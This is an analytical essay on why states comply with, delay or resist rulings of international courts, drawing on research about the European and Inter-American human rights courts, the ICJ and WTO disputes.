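The European court usually leaves the choice of reforms to the state, so its record is hard to sort by type of order. The Committee of Ministers instead sorts cases into leading ones, which reveal a new problem and often require a change of law or practice, and repetitive ones, which concern a problem it already knows about. According to the Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions of the European Court* (2026), the committee closed 949 cases in 2025, including 194 leading ones. At the end of the year, 3,889 cases remained open, 1,162 of them leading.

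During the year, the committee closed about 14% of the leading cases before it and about 22% of the repetitive ones. Of the leading cases still open at the end of the year, 526 (45%) were more than five years old.

Old cases do get resolved. Of the leading cases the committee closed in 2025, 85 had been open for more than five years, up from 45 the year before. The Council of Europe's *Widespread progress implementing European Court of Human Rights rulings, but challenges remain* reports that the leading cases closed that year came from 37 of the 46 member states. Some closures follow substantial reforms. In 2025 the committee ended its supervision of a judgment about an Armenian judge who had lost his post and could not challenge the decision in court, after constitutional reforms had created an independent council with full power over judicial discipline. A case that is still open may also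 involve a reform that is well under way.

Much of the long-term fall in open cases comes from a change in how the committee closes them. The number of open cases fell from 8,368 at the end of 2016 to 3,889 nine years later. But in 2017 the committee began closing repetitive cases once the state had done what it owed to the individual victims, even if the underlying problem remained. The number of open leading cases fell only from 1,289 to 1,162 over the same nine years, and it has grown since 2019.

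These totals leave out Russia, which stopped being a member in 2022 and no longer communicates with the committee about judgments. At the end of 2025, another 3,025 cases were pending against Russia, and it owed more than three billion euros in compensation and interest.

European governments also pay more reliably than they reform, although some pay late or not at all. In 2025 the committee recorded payment in 831 cases, 599 of them (72%) within the deadline. In another 691 cases it was still waiting for proof of payment more than six months after the deadline. Ukraine and Azerbaijan accounted for almost two-thirds of these. The war has made it hard for Ukraine to locate and pay people. Even payment, the easiest remedy, depends on a government's willingness to take part. Azerbaijan stopped sending the committee information in March 2025, and its recorded on-time payments dropped from 25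 in 2024 to one in 2025.

### Paying without reform

A state can pay compensation for its violations for years without dealing with their cause. By mid-2013, according to Gonzalez-Salzberg, Guatemala had fully paid eight of the eleven compensation orders against it and part of the other three. It had published eight of nine judgments in full and made five of the seven apologies ordered. But it had completed none of the twelve orders to prosecute, and in nine of them it had punished nobody since the ruling. It had fully carried out one of six orders to change its laws.

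The pattern appears even within a single case. In 2004 the court ordered Guatemala to pay about $7.9 million over the military's massacre of 268 people at Plan de Sánchez, an indigenous village, and to prosecute those responsible. Nine years later Guatemala had paid part of the money, published the judgment and publicly acknowledged its responsibility, but it had not yet fulfilled the order to prosecute.

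Malta has similarly left a gap in its law open. A judgment that became final in January 2016 found that detainees had no effective way to complain about their living conditions. In *J.B. and Others*, which the committee received in 2025, the European court found the situation unchanged, this time in immigration centres whose detainees included people presumed to be minors. Malta made eight payments that year, all on time, but the committee was still waiting for proof of two others that were long overdue.

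In Hungary the pattern extends across many cases. The country made 78 of its 82 recorded payments on time in 2025, and the committee closed 98 cases against it. Only six of those were leading cases, and the number of leading cases still open rose from 47 to 49. More than half of the open leading cases were over five years old. The Council of Europe cautions that closing repetitive cases is weak evidence of progress, because it shows only that the state has put things right for the individual applicants.

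Payment records do not show why governments pay compensation but go no further. Some may find compensation cheaper than reform and treat it as a running cost. Others may want reform but cannot get it through the legislature or the courts. Guatemala's government could pay and apologise on its own authority, but it could not convict anyone, so its record fits either explanation.

The sums the European court awards probably put little pressure on most European governments. In 2025 it awarded €99.6 million against member states, of which Romania owed €69.1 million, leaving about €30 million for the other 45. Larger awards might make reform look cheaper by comparison, but Haglund and Parente's results suggest that states would be slower to pay them, so an award large enough to change a government's policy may go unpaid. The results also suggest that each payment order a state has already received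 makes it about 5% less likely to pay the next one in any given year.

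## How the wording of an order affects compliance

Judges decide how precisely to describe a reform, though they cannot make it cheap or popular. The Inter-American Court has ordered states to pay each victim a stated sum. It has also ordered them to train their police in human rights, while leaving most details of the programme open. A government that doesn't pay the sum is plainly in breach, but one that was told to train its police can hold a single afternoon of training and say it has complied.

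A precise order is risky for a court. Judges usually know less than the ministry concerned, so they may order the wrong thing. And if a government openly refuses to comply, everyone can see that the court was powerless. A vague order lets officials use what they know, but also lets them stall. A tribunal ruling on AI would face the same choice between precise and vague orders.

*Rational Remedies* (Staton and Romero 2019) models how clearly a court chooses to word its orders. In the model, the court decides how clear to make an order, and a government that would rather change nothing decides how far to depart from it. The government loses public support when it departs from the order, and loses more when the order is clear, because people can tell what it failed to do. The court also loses something when people see the government defy it. The judges are unsure how to achieve the result they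 want, more so for some tasks than for others, but the government knows how.

The model predicts that states will comply more with clear orders, but that judges will write vaguer ones when they are less sure how to get the result they want. A court that cares about results will therefore accept some non-compliance so that officials can use their knowledge. This is why Staton and Romero warn against treating a low compliance rate as proof of a weak court.

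### Clear and vague orders in the Americas

Staton and Romero tested the model on 292 remedies from 45 cases that the Inter-American Court decided between 2005 and 2009. A research assistant rated how clear each order was. The orders in *Montero Aranguren* v. Venezuela, a case about the killing of prison inmates, ranged from clear to vague. The order to pay $75,000 for each of 37 victims was clear. An order to apologise publicly within six months was somewhat clear, since it left the place and form open. An order to set up human rights training for police and prison staff was vague. Clear and somewhat clear orders had similar results, so Staton and Romero combined them.

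States complied with 40% of the clear orders and 14% of the vague ones. They delayed or resisted 74% of the clear orders and 96% of the vague ones. The assistant who rated the orders had also read the court's compliance reports, which might have biased her ratings, so a second person rated the orders without seeing the reports. Clarity still predicted compliance, but after Staton and Romero corrected for testing eight relationships at once, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.072).

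A bigger problem is that the clear orders were mostly the easy ones. Staton and Romero assessed whether a reasonable person could carry out each type of order without making errors or needing policy expertise. Orders to pay money or publish a judgment met this standard. Orders to change a law, run a programme or investigate a crime did not, and the court was much less likely to word them clearly.

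They then estimated compliance in a typical case in two ways. The first assumes that a task's difficulty affects compliance only by leading judges to write vaguely, and it puts the chance of compliance at 65% for easy tasks and 47% for hard ones. The second also allows difficulty to affect compliance directly, which changes the figures to 78% and 37% and shrinks the estimated effect of clarity. The gap between easy and hard tasks grows from 18 to 41 percentage points, which suggests that more than half of the larger gap comes from the tasks themselves and the rest from the wording. This division is rough because the margin of error on the larger gap runs from 11 to 67 points.

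Wording probably still matters somewhat. States complied more often with clear orders even when Staton and Romero compared orders of the same type, and the result changed little when they left out orders for criminal investigations, which states seldom complete. Orders of the same type can differ greatly in detail. In *Escher*, the privacy case against Brazil, the court wrote only that the state "must investigate the facts that gave rise to the violations". In *Montero Aranguren*, it told Venezuela to remove legal obstacles to prosecution, protect witnesses, give the victims' relatives full access to the proceedings and publish the outcome.

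Judges might also write more clearly when they expect a state to obey, which would make clarity seem to affect compliance more than it does. Staton and Romero doubt that this explains much, since states failed to carry out most of the clear orders too, and the judges must have expected this. They still advise "a healthy degree of skepticism" about cause and effect, because nobody assigned the wording at random.

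### Naming the measure in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights usually lets a state choose its own reforms, but it tends to name specific measures in hard cases. In *Ürper and Others* (2009), it told Turkey which subsection of which law to revise so that the authorities would stop suspending whole periodicals.

In *Directing Compliance*, Stiansen (2019) argues that when a court names the measure a state must take, the state's progress is easier to monitor and supporters of compliance can more easily insist on a particular reform. He tested this on leading cases, counting a state as compliant once the Committee of Ministers had closed the case.

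Before matching, an open case with a named measure was less than half as likely to close at any given time as one without. The two groups of cases also differed in other ways, so Stiansen matched each case that had a named measure with the most similar case that had none. He looked for the same kinds of reform, the same rights violated, a similar date, and a state with similar political institutions and administrative capacity.

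The table converts his estimates into relative closing rates. A figure of 2 means that, at any given time, an open case with a named measure was twice as likely to close as one without.

| Comparison | Cases | Relative closing rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, no adjustment | 3,234 | 0.44 |
| All cases, adjusted for differences between cases and states | 2,959 | 1.27 |
| One matched case for each | 252 | 1.67 |
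| One matched case for each, with further adjustment | 249 | 2.03 |
| Two matched cases for each, with further adjustment | 337 | 1.26 (not statistically significant) |
| Matched within the same state, with further adjustment | 271 | 1.60 |

Stiansen prefers one-to-one matching because it pairs the most similar cases. But his estimate of 2.03 comes from only 76 closed cases, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.2. Based on the other rows, a modest gain seems more likely than a doubling.

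The judges' choice of which cases got specific orders skews the results in opposite directions in the two courts. The Inter-American judges were clearest about easy tasks, which makes clarity look more effective than it is. The European judges named measures in cases that were slow to close anyway, which hides any benefit of naming them. But if, among these hard cases, they chose the ones where they thought naming measures would work, even the matched figures overstate the benefit. They did seldom name measures in judgments against the states with the least accountable governments, where Stiansen found no benefit.

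Part of the gain may also come from how compliance is recorded. When a judgment names the law that a state has to change, the committee can easily tell when the state has finished, so it may close the case sooner even if the reform took just as long.

Stiansen also found no evidence that specific orders help most in states with many veto players, as they should if they worked by settling arguments inside a government about what to do. He thinks they more likely work by making compliance easier to monitor. In states with very weak bureaucracies, such as Albania and Bulgaria, naming the measure made no clear difference, perhaps because it takes competent officials to carry out even an exact instruction.

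Slovenia had such officials. In *Ališić and Others* (2014) the court ordered a scheme to repay people who had been unable to withdraw their foreign-currency savings since Yugoslavia broke up. The Slovenian government disagreed with the judgment and thought the cost was a heavy burden, but parliament passed a repayment law in July 2015. The government later said that compliance mattered for Slovenia's reputation as a credible partner.

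### A fixed sum and a duty to negotiate

In early 2018, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica exactly $378,890.59 for environmental damage in their border area. Nicaragua paid the full amount on 8 March that year, according to Webb's *Patience and Perseverance*.

The *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case went very differently. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of locks and dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned the work in 1989, fearing for Budapest's water supply, and Slovakia began damming the river in 1992. In 1997 the ICJ held that the treaty was still valid and that the two states had to negotiate in good faith over how to carry it out, taking newer environmental law into account. The talks broke down within a year. Slovakia asked for a further judgment to restart them, but dropped the request in 2017.

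*Hungary, Slovakia close to deal on Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros HPP, Hungarian energy minister confirms* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reported that the two governments were still working on a draft deal in July 2025, 28 years after the judgment. Slovak opposition politicians accused their environment minister of rushing, and objected that the deal would give up part of Slovakia's electricity output when no legal or time-bound obligation required it, according to TASR's *Environment Ministry Rejects PS Claims on Gabcikovo Talks as Fabrications*. This objection is easy to make when a duty to negotiate has no deadline. The lack of a deadline also makes it hard to say when, if ever, either state broke the duty.

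Wording cannot explain the whole difference in compliance, since paying less than $400,000 is a much smaller matter than deciding the future of a river. The judges also had some reason to be vague about the Danube, because the two governments knew far better than the court what arrangement they could accept.

A dispute between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda is a slightly fairer comparison, because the ICJ dealt with the same debt twice. In 2005 it left the two governments to agree on reparations for Uganda's military activities in the Congo, and said it would decide if they could not. That judgment set no amount or payment date. In 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay five yearly instalments of $65 million, each due on 1 September. Uganda had reportedly paid the first by the middle of that September.

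A precise order can still leave gaps. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan fishing and naval vessels in Nicaragua's waters, and to stop licensing fishing there. The order did not mention the Colombian navy's presence, and Colombia relied on that omission. A Colombian representative replied that the judges had "never ordered us to leave", and that the navy could stay to fight organised crime. The order was quite specific about what Colombia had to stop doing, though Webb blames vagueness in the judgment.

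### Rulings that are easier to defend at home

Governments also have to justify compliance to people who may doubt that the court was right, and a split vote among the judges gives those people a reason for doubt. *The dilemma of dissent*, an article in The Loop by Stiansen's co-author on a study of international human rights courts, describes their evidence that courts have good reason to keep disagreements private. The Court of Justice of the European Union already publishes no dissenting opinions. The finding needs some caution because judges are more likely to split over difficult or contentious cases, which states may resist however the judges vote. Hiding dissent also makes a court less transparent, which may reduce public trust in it.

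A government may find a ruling easier to defend if it won part of the case. Creamer (2016), in *Dilemmas of Delegation*, examined this in 125 World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes in which the losing government had to change something. She measured the share of findings in each ruling that favoured that government. She proposed that ministers could show legislators what they had successfully defended, then say the WTO left them no choice about the rest.

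Where the legislature had to act, disputes with a larger share of findings in the government's favour were resolved faster, though Creamer describes the effect as small. Where ministers or officials could make the change alone, the share made no detectable difference. This pattern fits the idea that ministers use these partial victories to persuade legislators.

In the raw figures, however, the 34 disputes in which the government lost on every claim took less than two years to resolve on average, about half as long as the others. Creamer treats them separately. Many were early disputes with few claims, and she suspects that some governments wanted to lose so that they could push through a reform. She also counts disputes as resolved even when a settlement left part of the offending policy in place. The United States ended a long dispute with Brazil over cotton subsidies by changing its programme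 and paying $300 million, but it continued to support its cotton farmers.

Creamer's main example is a Canadian patent law. The European Union had challenged two exceptions for makers of generic drugs. One let them develop and test a drug for regulatory approval before the patent ran out, and the other let them stockpile it during the patent's last six months. In 2000 a WTO panel upheld the testing exception and ruled against stockpiling. Ministers presented this as a victory, since the generic drug industry cared more about testing. In 2001 they got a bill removing the stockpiling exception through parliament in a little over five months.

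The same bill also carried out a ruling in a case the United States had brought over the length of older patents. Canada had lost that case on the only claim, so it could not point to a partial victory, yet parliament approved the change just as quickly.

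## Domestic actors who help or block compliance

International courts address their rulings to the whole state but deal mainly with its foreign ministry. When a ruling calls for a new law or a trial, the ministry has to persuade legislators, prosecutors or judges who took no part in the case and may know little about the court. Other people in the country may also gain or lose from a ruling. A trade ruling can help a factory that buys imported steel and hurt one that makes steel at home, and a human rights ruling can please victims' families and alarm the army.

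### Compliance coalitions

Hillebrecht (2013), in *Compliance with Human Rights Tribunals*, argues that no executive can carry out human rights rulings alone. In her account, the most successful cases depend on a coalition in which the executive starts the process, legislators write the new policy, and judges strike down old laws and try the people responsible. Campaigners can add pressure, including at supervision hearings, and journalists can tell the public what the state still has to do.

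Her data fit this account. States carried out payments and symbolic measures, which a ministry can often handle alone, far more often than reforms or prosecutions.

The members of a coalition also need a reason to act. Hillebrecht studied seven countries and found three kinds of motive. Colombia's governments complied partly to signal a commitment to human rights to their own citizens and abroad. Governments in Argentina and Portugal used rulings to support reforms at home. The United Kingdom complied grudgingly, to uphold its long commitment to the rule of law and to set an example for other countries. But these are mostly a government's motives, and a judge who has to reopen an old case may not share any of them.

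In *Bulacio*, a case about a teenager who died after police detained him, the Inter-American Court ordered Argentina to reopen proceedings that its Supreme Court had closed because the time limit for prosecution had passed. According to *Courts Resisting Courts*, the Supreme Court thought the international judges were wrong on the law but complied anyway, and Argentine lawyers were indignant that it did. The president could not have reopened the case, so the outcome depended on these reluctant judges. Even so, by the end of 2010, the Inter-American Court had not found that Argentina had fully complied with any order to prosecute.

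In Venezuela, the judges needed for compliance refused to cooperate. In *Apitz* (2008), the Inter-American Court told the country to reinstate three judges it had dismissed. Venezuela's Supreme Court manages the judiciary, so it would have had to reinstate them. Instead, it urged the government to leave the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction, and the government renounced the American Convention four years later. Because both branches were hostile to the Inter-American Court, there was nobody in power to build a coalition for compliance around.

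A court that cooperates once may not do so again. Huneeus's *Rejecting the Inter-American Court* examines rulings that the high courts of Argentina, Chile and Venezuela refused to follow.

### National judges and prosecutors

*Courts Resisting Courts* also has figures on who has to act, beyond the single cases of *Bulacio* and *Apitz*. Huneeus sorted 285 orders from 60 Inter-American cases, leaving out compensation, by the bodies that had to carry them out. Each case had at least one order that required action by the justice system.

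| Who had to act | Number of orders | Fully carried out by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive alone | 177 | 44% |
| Executive and judges | About 16 | 36% |
| Executive and legislature | 23 | 22% |
| Executive and prosecutors | 19 | 21% |
| Executive, prosecutors and judges | 50 | 2% |

Compliance falls as more bodies become involved, although the three middle rows contain so few orders that their ranking means little. The number of bodies cannot be the whole explanation. States carried out 44% of the orders that needed only the executive, 36% of those that needed the executive and judges, and 21% of those that needed the executive and prosecutors. If judges and prosecutors each lowered the rate by the same proportion when both were needed, states would have carried out about 17% of the orders that needed all three bodies, but they carried out only 2%. Most of those orders were to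 prosecute and punish serious crimes, and the suspects often had powerful friends.

Huneeus accepts that these prosecutions are hard, but doubts that difficulty explains the rest of the pattern. Orders that only the executive had to carry out included training hundreds of officials and setting up a DNA database to identify victims, while some of the orders that also needed judges required little more than erasing a criminal record. Some of the countries were also willing to prosecute. Argentina and Chile have prosecuted more people for the abuses of a former dictatorship than any other country in the Americas, yet neither had completed an Inter-American order to prosecute.

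Her explanation is that the executive has to appear before the Inter-American Court and looks after the country's reputation abroad, while judges do neither. The court does not send judges its orders, and national law often leaves unclear whether they have to follow those orders. They may also resent the ruling. Victims have to try the national courts first, so a ruling in their favour implies that the country's own judges got it wrong. Some of those judges had also served under a dictatorship and failed to pursue its crimes at the time.

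Prosecutors have their own reasons to hold back. Reforms across Latin America made them independent of the executive and freer to choose their cases. They have to weigh an old crime that is expensive to investigate and politically dangerous against recent murders.

Judges in the European Union have a much easier relationship with their international court than judges under the Inter-American Court, which gives national judges instructions they did not ask for. EU judges mostly decide for themselves when to send their court a question, and they tend to do so when an answer would be useful to them.

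Huneeus therefore proposes that the Inter-American Court divide its orders by the national body that must act, and involve judges and prosecutors from the judgment onwards. It could also defer to national high courts on some points of procedure and cite their judgments when they support its own. These proposals are untested, and she concedes that some judiciaries are too corrupt, or too close to powerful people, to make good partners. Ordering only compensation would be a simpler way to raise the compliance rate, but the court would no longer order the prosecutions that many victims care about most.

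### Veto players in trade disputes

Compliance with trade rulings also depends on national institutions. In the United States, federal law prevails over a conflicting WTO ruling until Congress or the executive changes that law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization (WTO) Decisions and Their Effect in U.S. Law*. Federal law also stops companies from suing over a breach of WTO rules. In *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court later took a similar view of an International Court of Justice judgment.

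In *The Supply Side of Compliance with the WTO*, Brewster and Chilton compared WTO cases the United States lost where the executive could comply on its own with those where Congress had to act. Of the 37 cases the United States had lost, it had fully complied in 24 by early 2012. In their models, needing Congress raised the probability of non-compliance by 42 to 63 percentage points. The difference remained after they controlled for the affected industry's donations to politicians. But only seven cases needed Congress, and Chilton later wrote in *Veto Players and Compliance with International Law* that it was very hard to draw definite conclusions from so small a sample.

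Lauren Peritz, a political scientist, extended the question to all WTO members. She looked at veto players, the domestic actors who must agree before policy can change, and considered political divisions as well as formal checks. For example, she treated a second chamber as more of an obstacle when the government's opponents control it.

A government can repeal one trade barrier and quietly put up another, so Peritz looked for compliance in the trade itself. Her method, called synthetic control, estimates how much the losing country would have imported if there had been no ruling. It starts with the country's imports of the disputed product from the complaining country before the dispute. It then looks for a weighted average of other trade flows that rose and fell in step with those imports. After the ruling, that average serves as the estimate of what would otherwise have happened:

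effect of the ruling = actual imports − weighted average of the comparison flows

Suppose a country imported $100 million of steel pipe a year before a dispute, and the weighted average was also $100 million. Some years after the ruling, the country's imports have risen to $130 million and the average to $120 million. The ruling's estimated effect is the $10 million difference between the two, rather than the $30 million increase that a simple before-and-after comparison would give. If imports exceed the weighted average, Peritz infers that the country complied.

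This is closer to a measure of effectiveness than of compliance. A government that removed a barrier after foreign exporters had found other customers would appear not to have complied. A rise in demand that did not affect the comparison flows could make a government that kept its barrier appear to have complied.

Peritz found in her dissertation, *Why Comply?*, that failures to comply were widespread and more common in countries with more veto players. She has since built a database, described in *Book and WTO Dispute Data*, that directly records whether, when and how each losing government changed its policy, with supporting documents such as government records and press releases.

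Her 2022 book, *Delivering on Promises*, uses both approaches, and they lead to the same conclusion. Squatrito (2024) reports in a review of the book that the link between veto players and non-compliance held up in most of the statistical models. The models accounted for late and partial compliance, democracy, federalism, and selection effects from states' choices about which disputes to take to the WTO. They did not account for how clearly the rulings were written, and all the disputes began before the final crisis of the WTO's appeal body.

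Peritz found a similar pattern in trade cases at the Court of Justice of the European Union. When one of the 15 older member states lost, its imports from the rest of the EU usually rose modestly, but not if it had many veto players. Disputes against states with many veto players also lasted longer on average at both the EU court and the WTO. The delay was greater at the WTO, which Peritz attributes to its lower penalties for non-compliance. Squatrito is less sure that a court's design makes much difference, because two very different systems produced such similar results.

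In *Book Talk*, an interview about the book, Peritz (2023) gives an example from Canada. Under a 2009 law, Ontario paid higher prices for renewable energy from producers that used Canadian equipment. Japan and the EU challenged the law at the WTO and won, and Canada lost its appeal. Some people in Canada wanted to comply and avoid retaliation, but the provincial government liked the law and refused to change it. The federal and provincial governments negotiated for many rounds before the threat of retaliation led to a new policy. The delay gave Ontario's firms much of the help that the province had wanted for them.

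Ontario's refusal was deliberate. In other countries, a divided government may just take longer to agree, and Squatrito doubts that Peritz has shown which explanation is more common. The explanation affects how other states should respond, because retaliation may move a government that is stalling, but one that is struggling to assemble a majority may need time more than threats.

### Industries on both sides

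Veto players also need a reason to use their power, and a protected industry often gives them one. Peritz mentions American cotton subsidies, which the WTO ruled against. Some legislators would gladly have ended them, but those from farming districts wanted to keep them for their constituents.

If politically influential industries can delay compliance, the same government should comply quickly with some rulings and slowly with others. *Compliance with WTO Dispute Rulings* (Spilker 2012) tested this on 96 rulings in disputes filed up to 2006. Spilker measured the time from the ruling until the complaining country officially accepted that the other side had complied. She treated agriculture as the influential industry because farmers are good at organising and finding allies. She also distinguished tariffs and quotas, which are fairly simple to change, from more complex barriers such as subsidies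 and safety rules.

Disputes over tariffs or quotas outside agriculture ended soonest. By comparison, the chance that an open dispute would end in compliance at any given time was 86% lower when a tariff or quota protected farmers, and 90% lower when a complex barrier protected another industry. Disputes that combined agriculture with a complex barrier took about as long as those two slower groups, though Spilker had expected them to take the longest. Her working paper is an unfinished draft, and in one passage she contradicts her own estimates by calling disputes over farm tariffs the fastest. Disputes over complex barriers may last longer because governments choose such barriers for being slow to remove, as Spilker argues, or just because a safety rule takes longer to rewrite than a tariff.

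Opposition to compliance can also come from outside industry. Spilker notes that when the United States challenged Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops, farmers, consumer groups, environmentalists and left-wing parties all defended the restrictions. Little money was at stake, but European governments found it almost impossible to give way.

Some companies want their government to lose a trade dispute, or at least to comply quickly once it has lost, because import restrictions make the foreign parts they depend on more expensive. *Firms’ Integration into Value Chains and Compliance with Adverse WTO Panel Rulings* compares four disputes brought against the United States or Canada. It finds that firms in regional and global supply chains push for compliance when a ruling concerns restrictions on imports they rely on, and that governments then comply sooner. The four cases make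 this pattern plausible but are too few to show how often it occurs.

A court ruling can mobilise opponents of compliance as well as supporters. The political scientist Stephen Chaudoin argues that researchers have paid too much attention to the groups that a ruling encourages to press for compliance (*International Institutions Mobilize*, Duck of Minerva, 2013). Groups that would lose from compliance are likely to fight it, as AI companies might fight a limit on training runs. Such opponents almost always exist, because governments would have little need for an international institution if nobody at home resisted cooperation. Publicity around a ruling may therefore do little to improve compliance if it mobilises opponents as much as supporters.

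### When voters oppose compliance

Politicians also have to consider what voters will think. Bowen, Broz and Muendler (2021) studied how WTO Appellate Body rulings affected the 2016 US presidential election. For each county, they calculated the share of jobs in industries that the rulings had affected. Counties more exposed to rulings against the United States moved further towards the Republican candidate between 2012 and 2016.

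Those industries might have been in trouble anyway, so the researchers used the WTO's random assignment of appeal judges to predict the rulings, which gave them variation unrelated to the counties. Their preliminary result suggests that adverse rulings can have electoral consequences. Voters may have been reacting to lost jobs without knowing about the ruling, but a politician who fears losing those districts has the same reason to resist the next ruling.

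Parente (2019), in *Past Regret, Future Fear*, argues that the public often does not want its government to comply with human rights rulings that implicate the military, although researchers have usually assumed that it does. Armies in several Latin American countries committed serious abuses under recent dictatorships, but many people still trust them, and some voters would rather leave the past alone. A president who supports human rights may then have to choose between complying with the ruling and keeping voters' support.

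Parente tested this with the Inter-American Court's rulings up to 2014. She reasoned that leaders pay more attention to public opinion when they are more likely to lose power, either because an election is near or because the risk of a coup is higher. Both threats should therefore make compliance more likely where people distrust the army and less likely where they trust it, and she found this pattern for both.

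She then repeated the election test on rulings that did not implicate the military, and the pattern disappeared. This makes her explanation more convincing, because if governments complied more or less before elections for some unrelated reason, trust in the army should have mattered equally in both groups of cases. But trust in the army may be correlated with other features of a country, such as how long ago its dictatorship ended, and these might also affect how a government handles cases against soldiers.

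Her findings suggest that more democracy does not always mean more compliance, because an election can push a government towards or away from carrying out a ruling, depending on what voters want. The effect may also vary between cases in the same country, since the public can sympathise with a murdered child and still oppose the trial of a popular general.

### When checks on the executive help

Many human rights scholars hold that independent national courts improve compliance, while Peritz's results suggest that dividing power makes it worse. These views conflict less than they appear to, because a check on the executive can help or block compliance.

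Vetoes protect existing policy, so a divided government makes it hard for a new leader to abandon commitments the state is keeping. It also makes it hard to change a law after a court rules that the law breaks those commitments. Squatrito finds both effects in Peritz's account, in which domestic checks make a state's promises more credible at first but can later lock in a violation.

Some bodies can also act without the executive's agreement. Suppose a president, a legislature and a supreme court each have an even chance of supporting a ruling, independently of one another. If all three must agree before anything changes, the chance of compliance is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If any one of them can carry out the ruling alone, it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Real institutions influence one another, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they show why it matters whether a body must consent, like a legislature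 that has to approve the repeal of a subsidy, or can act alone, like a court that can strike down an unlawful statute.

An independent judge who agrees with an international court can order a reluctant ministry to act, but one who disagrees can keep a case closed even when the president wants it reopened. Because independence makes judges harder to pressure in either direction, Huneeus expects more autonomous courts to be better both at holding governments to human rights treaties and at resisting the Inter-American Court.

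The balance between a ruling's supporters and opponents can change while compliance is still pending. The Human Rights Law Implementation Project traced about ten cases, or groups of related cases, in each of nine countries. Its researchers asked who supported and who opposed each ruling, and whether an outside event such as an election had shifted power between them. Counting veto players only on the day of the judgment would miss such a shift.

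Sorting people into allies and opponents can become circular if a court is called an ally because it complied. To predict compliance, researchers need to know where each body stood beforehand. Surveys of trust in the army provided this for Parente, and data on which firms relied on imports could provide it for the study of supply chains. How often judges already cite the international court may indicate where they stand. Huneeus reports that judges in Argentina, Colombia and Costa Rica refer to the Inter-American Court fairly often, while Chile's judges know less about international law. But citations would be an imperfect guide, because Argentina's high court followed the Inter-American Court in *Bulacio* and rejected it in another case.

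## Monitoring after the judgment

A ruling's supporters can lose interest or leave office long before the state has carried it out. They may also be unable to tell whether a ministry has started a promised reform. Some international bodies therefore keep a case open after the judgment and continue to ask the government what it has done, while others leave monitoring to the states in dispute.

### How the Inter-American Court supervises

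The American Convention does not explicitly give the Inter-American Court the power to supervise compliance with its judgments. The judges claimed that power in their first case, *Velásquez Rodríguez* against Honduras, by declaring in 1990 that the case would stay open until Honduras had paid the compensation in full. The court now keeps every case open until the state has carried out every order.

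*Oversight Hearings, Stakeholder Engagement, and Compliance in the Inter-American Court* (Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa, 2024) describes how the court monitors compliance with its judgments. The judgment usually requires the state to report on its progress within a year, and the court then asks for updates at intervals of six months to more than a year. The victims' lawyers and the Inter-American Commission can respond to each report. After comparing these accounts, the judges issue a resolution that marks each order in the judgment as pending, partly fulfilled or fulfilled. A resolution may explain how to comply, but it cannot change what the judgment requires. The judges stop supervising an order once they declare it fulfilled.

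Since November 2007 the court has also called the parties to supervision hearings. It can summon them to San José without the state's approval, but needs that approval to hold a hearing in the country itself. A hearing usually lasts about two hours. Government officials describe their progress, the victims' representatives and the commission respond, and each side can reply. Three or four judges then question them informally.

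Up to 2019, 91% of the hearings were private. At these, the judges sit at a round table without their gowns and behave more like mediators. They try to find out what is delaying compliance, suggest solutions and encourage the parties to agree on a timetable. In a case about Afro-descendant communities displaced from Colombia's Cacarica river basin, the court's president also proposed a way to monitor the timetable that involved the commission and court staff. Public hearings are more like trials, and journalists can attend. The first, in 2009, followed the deaths of several members of Paraguay's Sawhoyamaxa indigenous community, including children, while the state was failing to comply.

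The court sometimes checks compliance directly. In 2015 it set up a unit that works only on supervision and began sending delegates to the communities and projects that its orders concern. It had made only eight of these visits by the end of 2019. The court also asks outside bodies for information more often than it used to.

### What the hearings achieved

To find out whether hearings affect compliance, Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa followed all 1,878 remedies that the court ordered in 257 cases between 1989 and 2019. This gave 11,989 order-years, and the state completed the order in 747 of them. The court held 197 hearings, which covered 538 of the orders, some of them more than once.

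States completed about 6% of orders a year, whether or not the court held a hearing. Hearings may still have helped, because the court tended to hold them about harder orders. Rehabilitation, preventing repetition and prosecution made up 51% of the orders that hearings covered and only 27% of the rest. But judges worried about their reputation might also have picked cases where states were about to comply anyway, which would make hearings look more effective than they were.

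The researchers dealt with this in three ways. First, they matched each order with similar ones. For example, they compared an order requiring Argentina to prevent repetition, which had a hearing in 2015, with orders of the same type against Argentina between 2013 and 2017. Second, they weighted the orders so that both groups were similar in age, recent progress in the case and the strength of the country's civil society.

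Difference-in-differences, unlike matching, also allows for lasting differences that the researchers have not measured, by giving the orders chosen for hearings their own baseline:

chance of compliance = α + λ(order ever chosen for a hearing) + γ(after 2006) + δ(hearing this year) + other factors

Here α is the starting rate, λ is the lasting difference between orders chosen for hearings and other orders, γ is the change common to all orders after hearings began, and δ is the estimated effect of a hearing. A stricter version gave every order and every year its own baseline. The method assumes that, without hearings, the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same. From 1997 to 2007, states complied less often with the orders that later had hearings, but the gap showed no sign of widening.

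Finally, the researchers used event-history models, a form of the order-year method in which the yearly chance of compliance changes as an order ages.

| Comparison | Yearly chance without a hearing | Yearly chance with a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | About 6% | About 6% |
| Matching | About 2% | About 5% |
| Difference-in-differences, matched orders | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Event history, all orders | 10.8% | 13.8% |
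| Event history, matched orders | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Event history, all orders, private hearings only | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Event history, strong civil society | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| Event history, strong civil society, private hearings only | 3.0% | 7.1% |

The levels vary because the methods weight and adjust the orders differently, but the adjusted gains are all between about 2 and 4 percentage points. Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa put the gain at about 3 points. That is small in absolute terms, but it can double the chance of compliance where that chance was low.

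Private hearings did at least as well as hearings in general, so the benefit does not seem to depend on shaming a government in front of journalists. Public hearings might work too, but they covered only 84 order-years, probably too few to tell.

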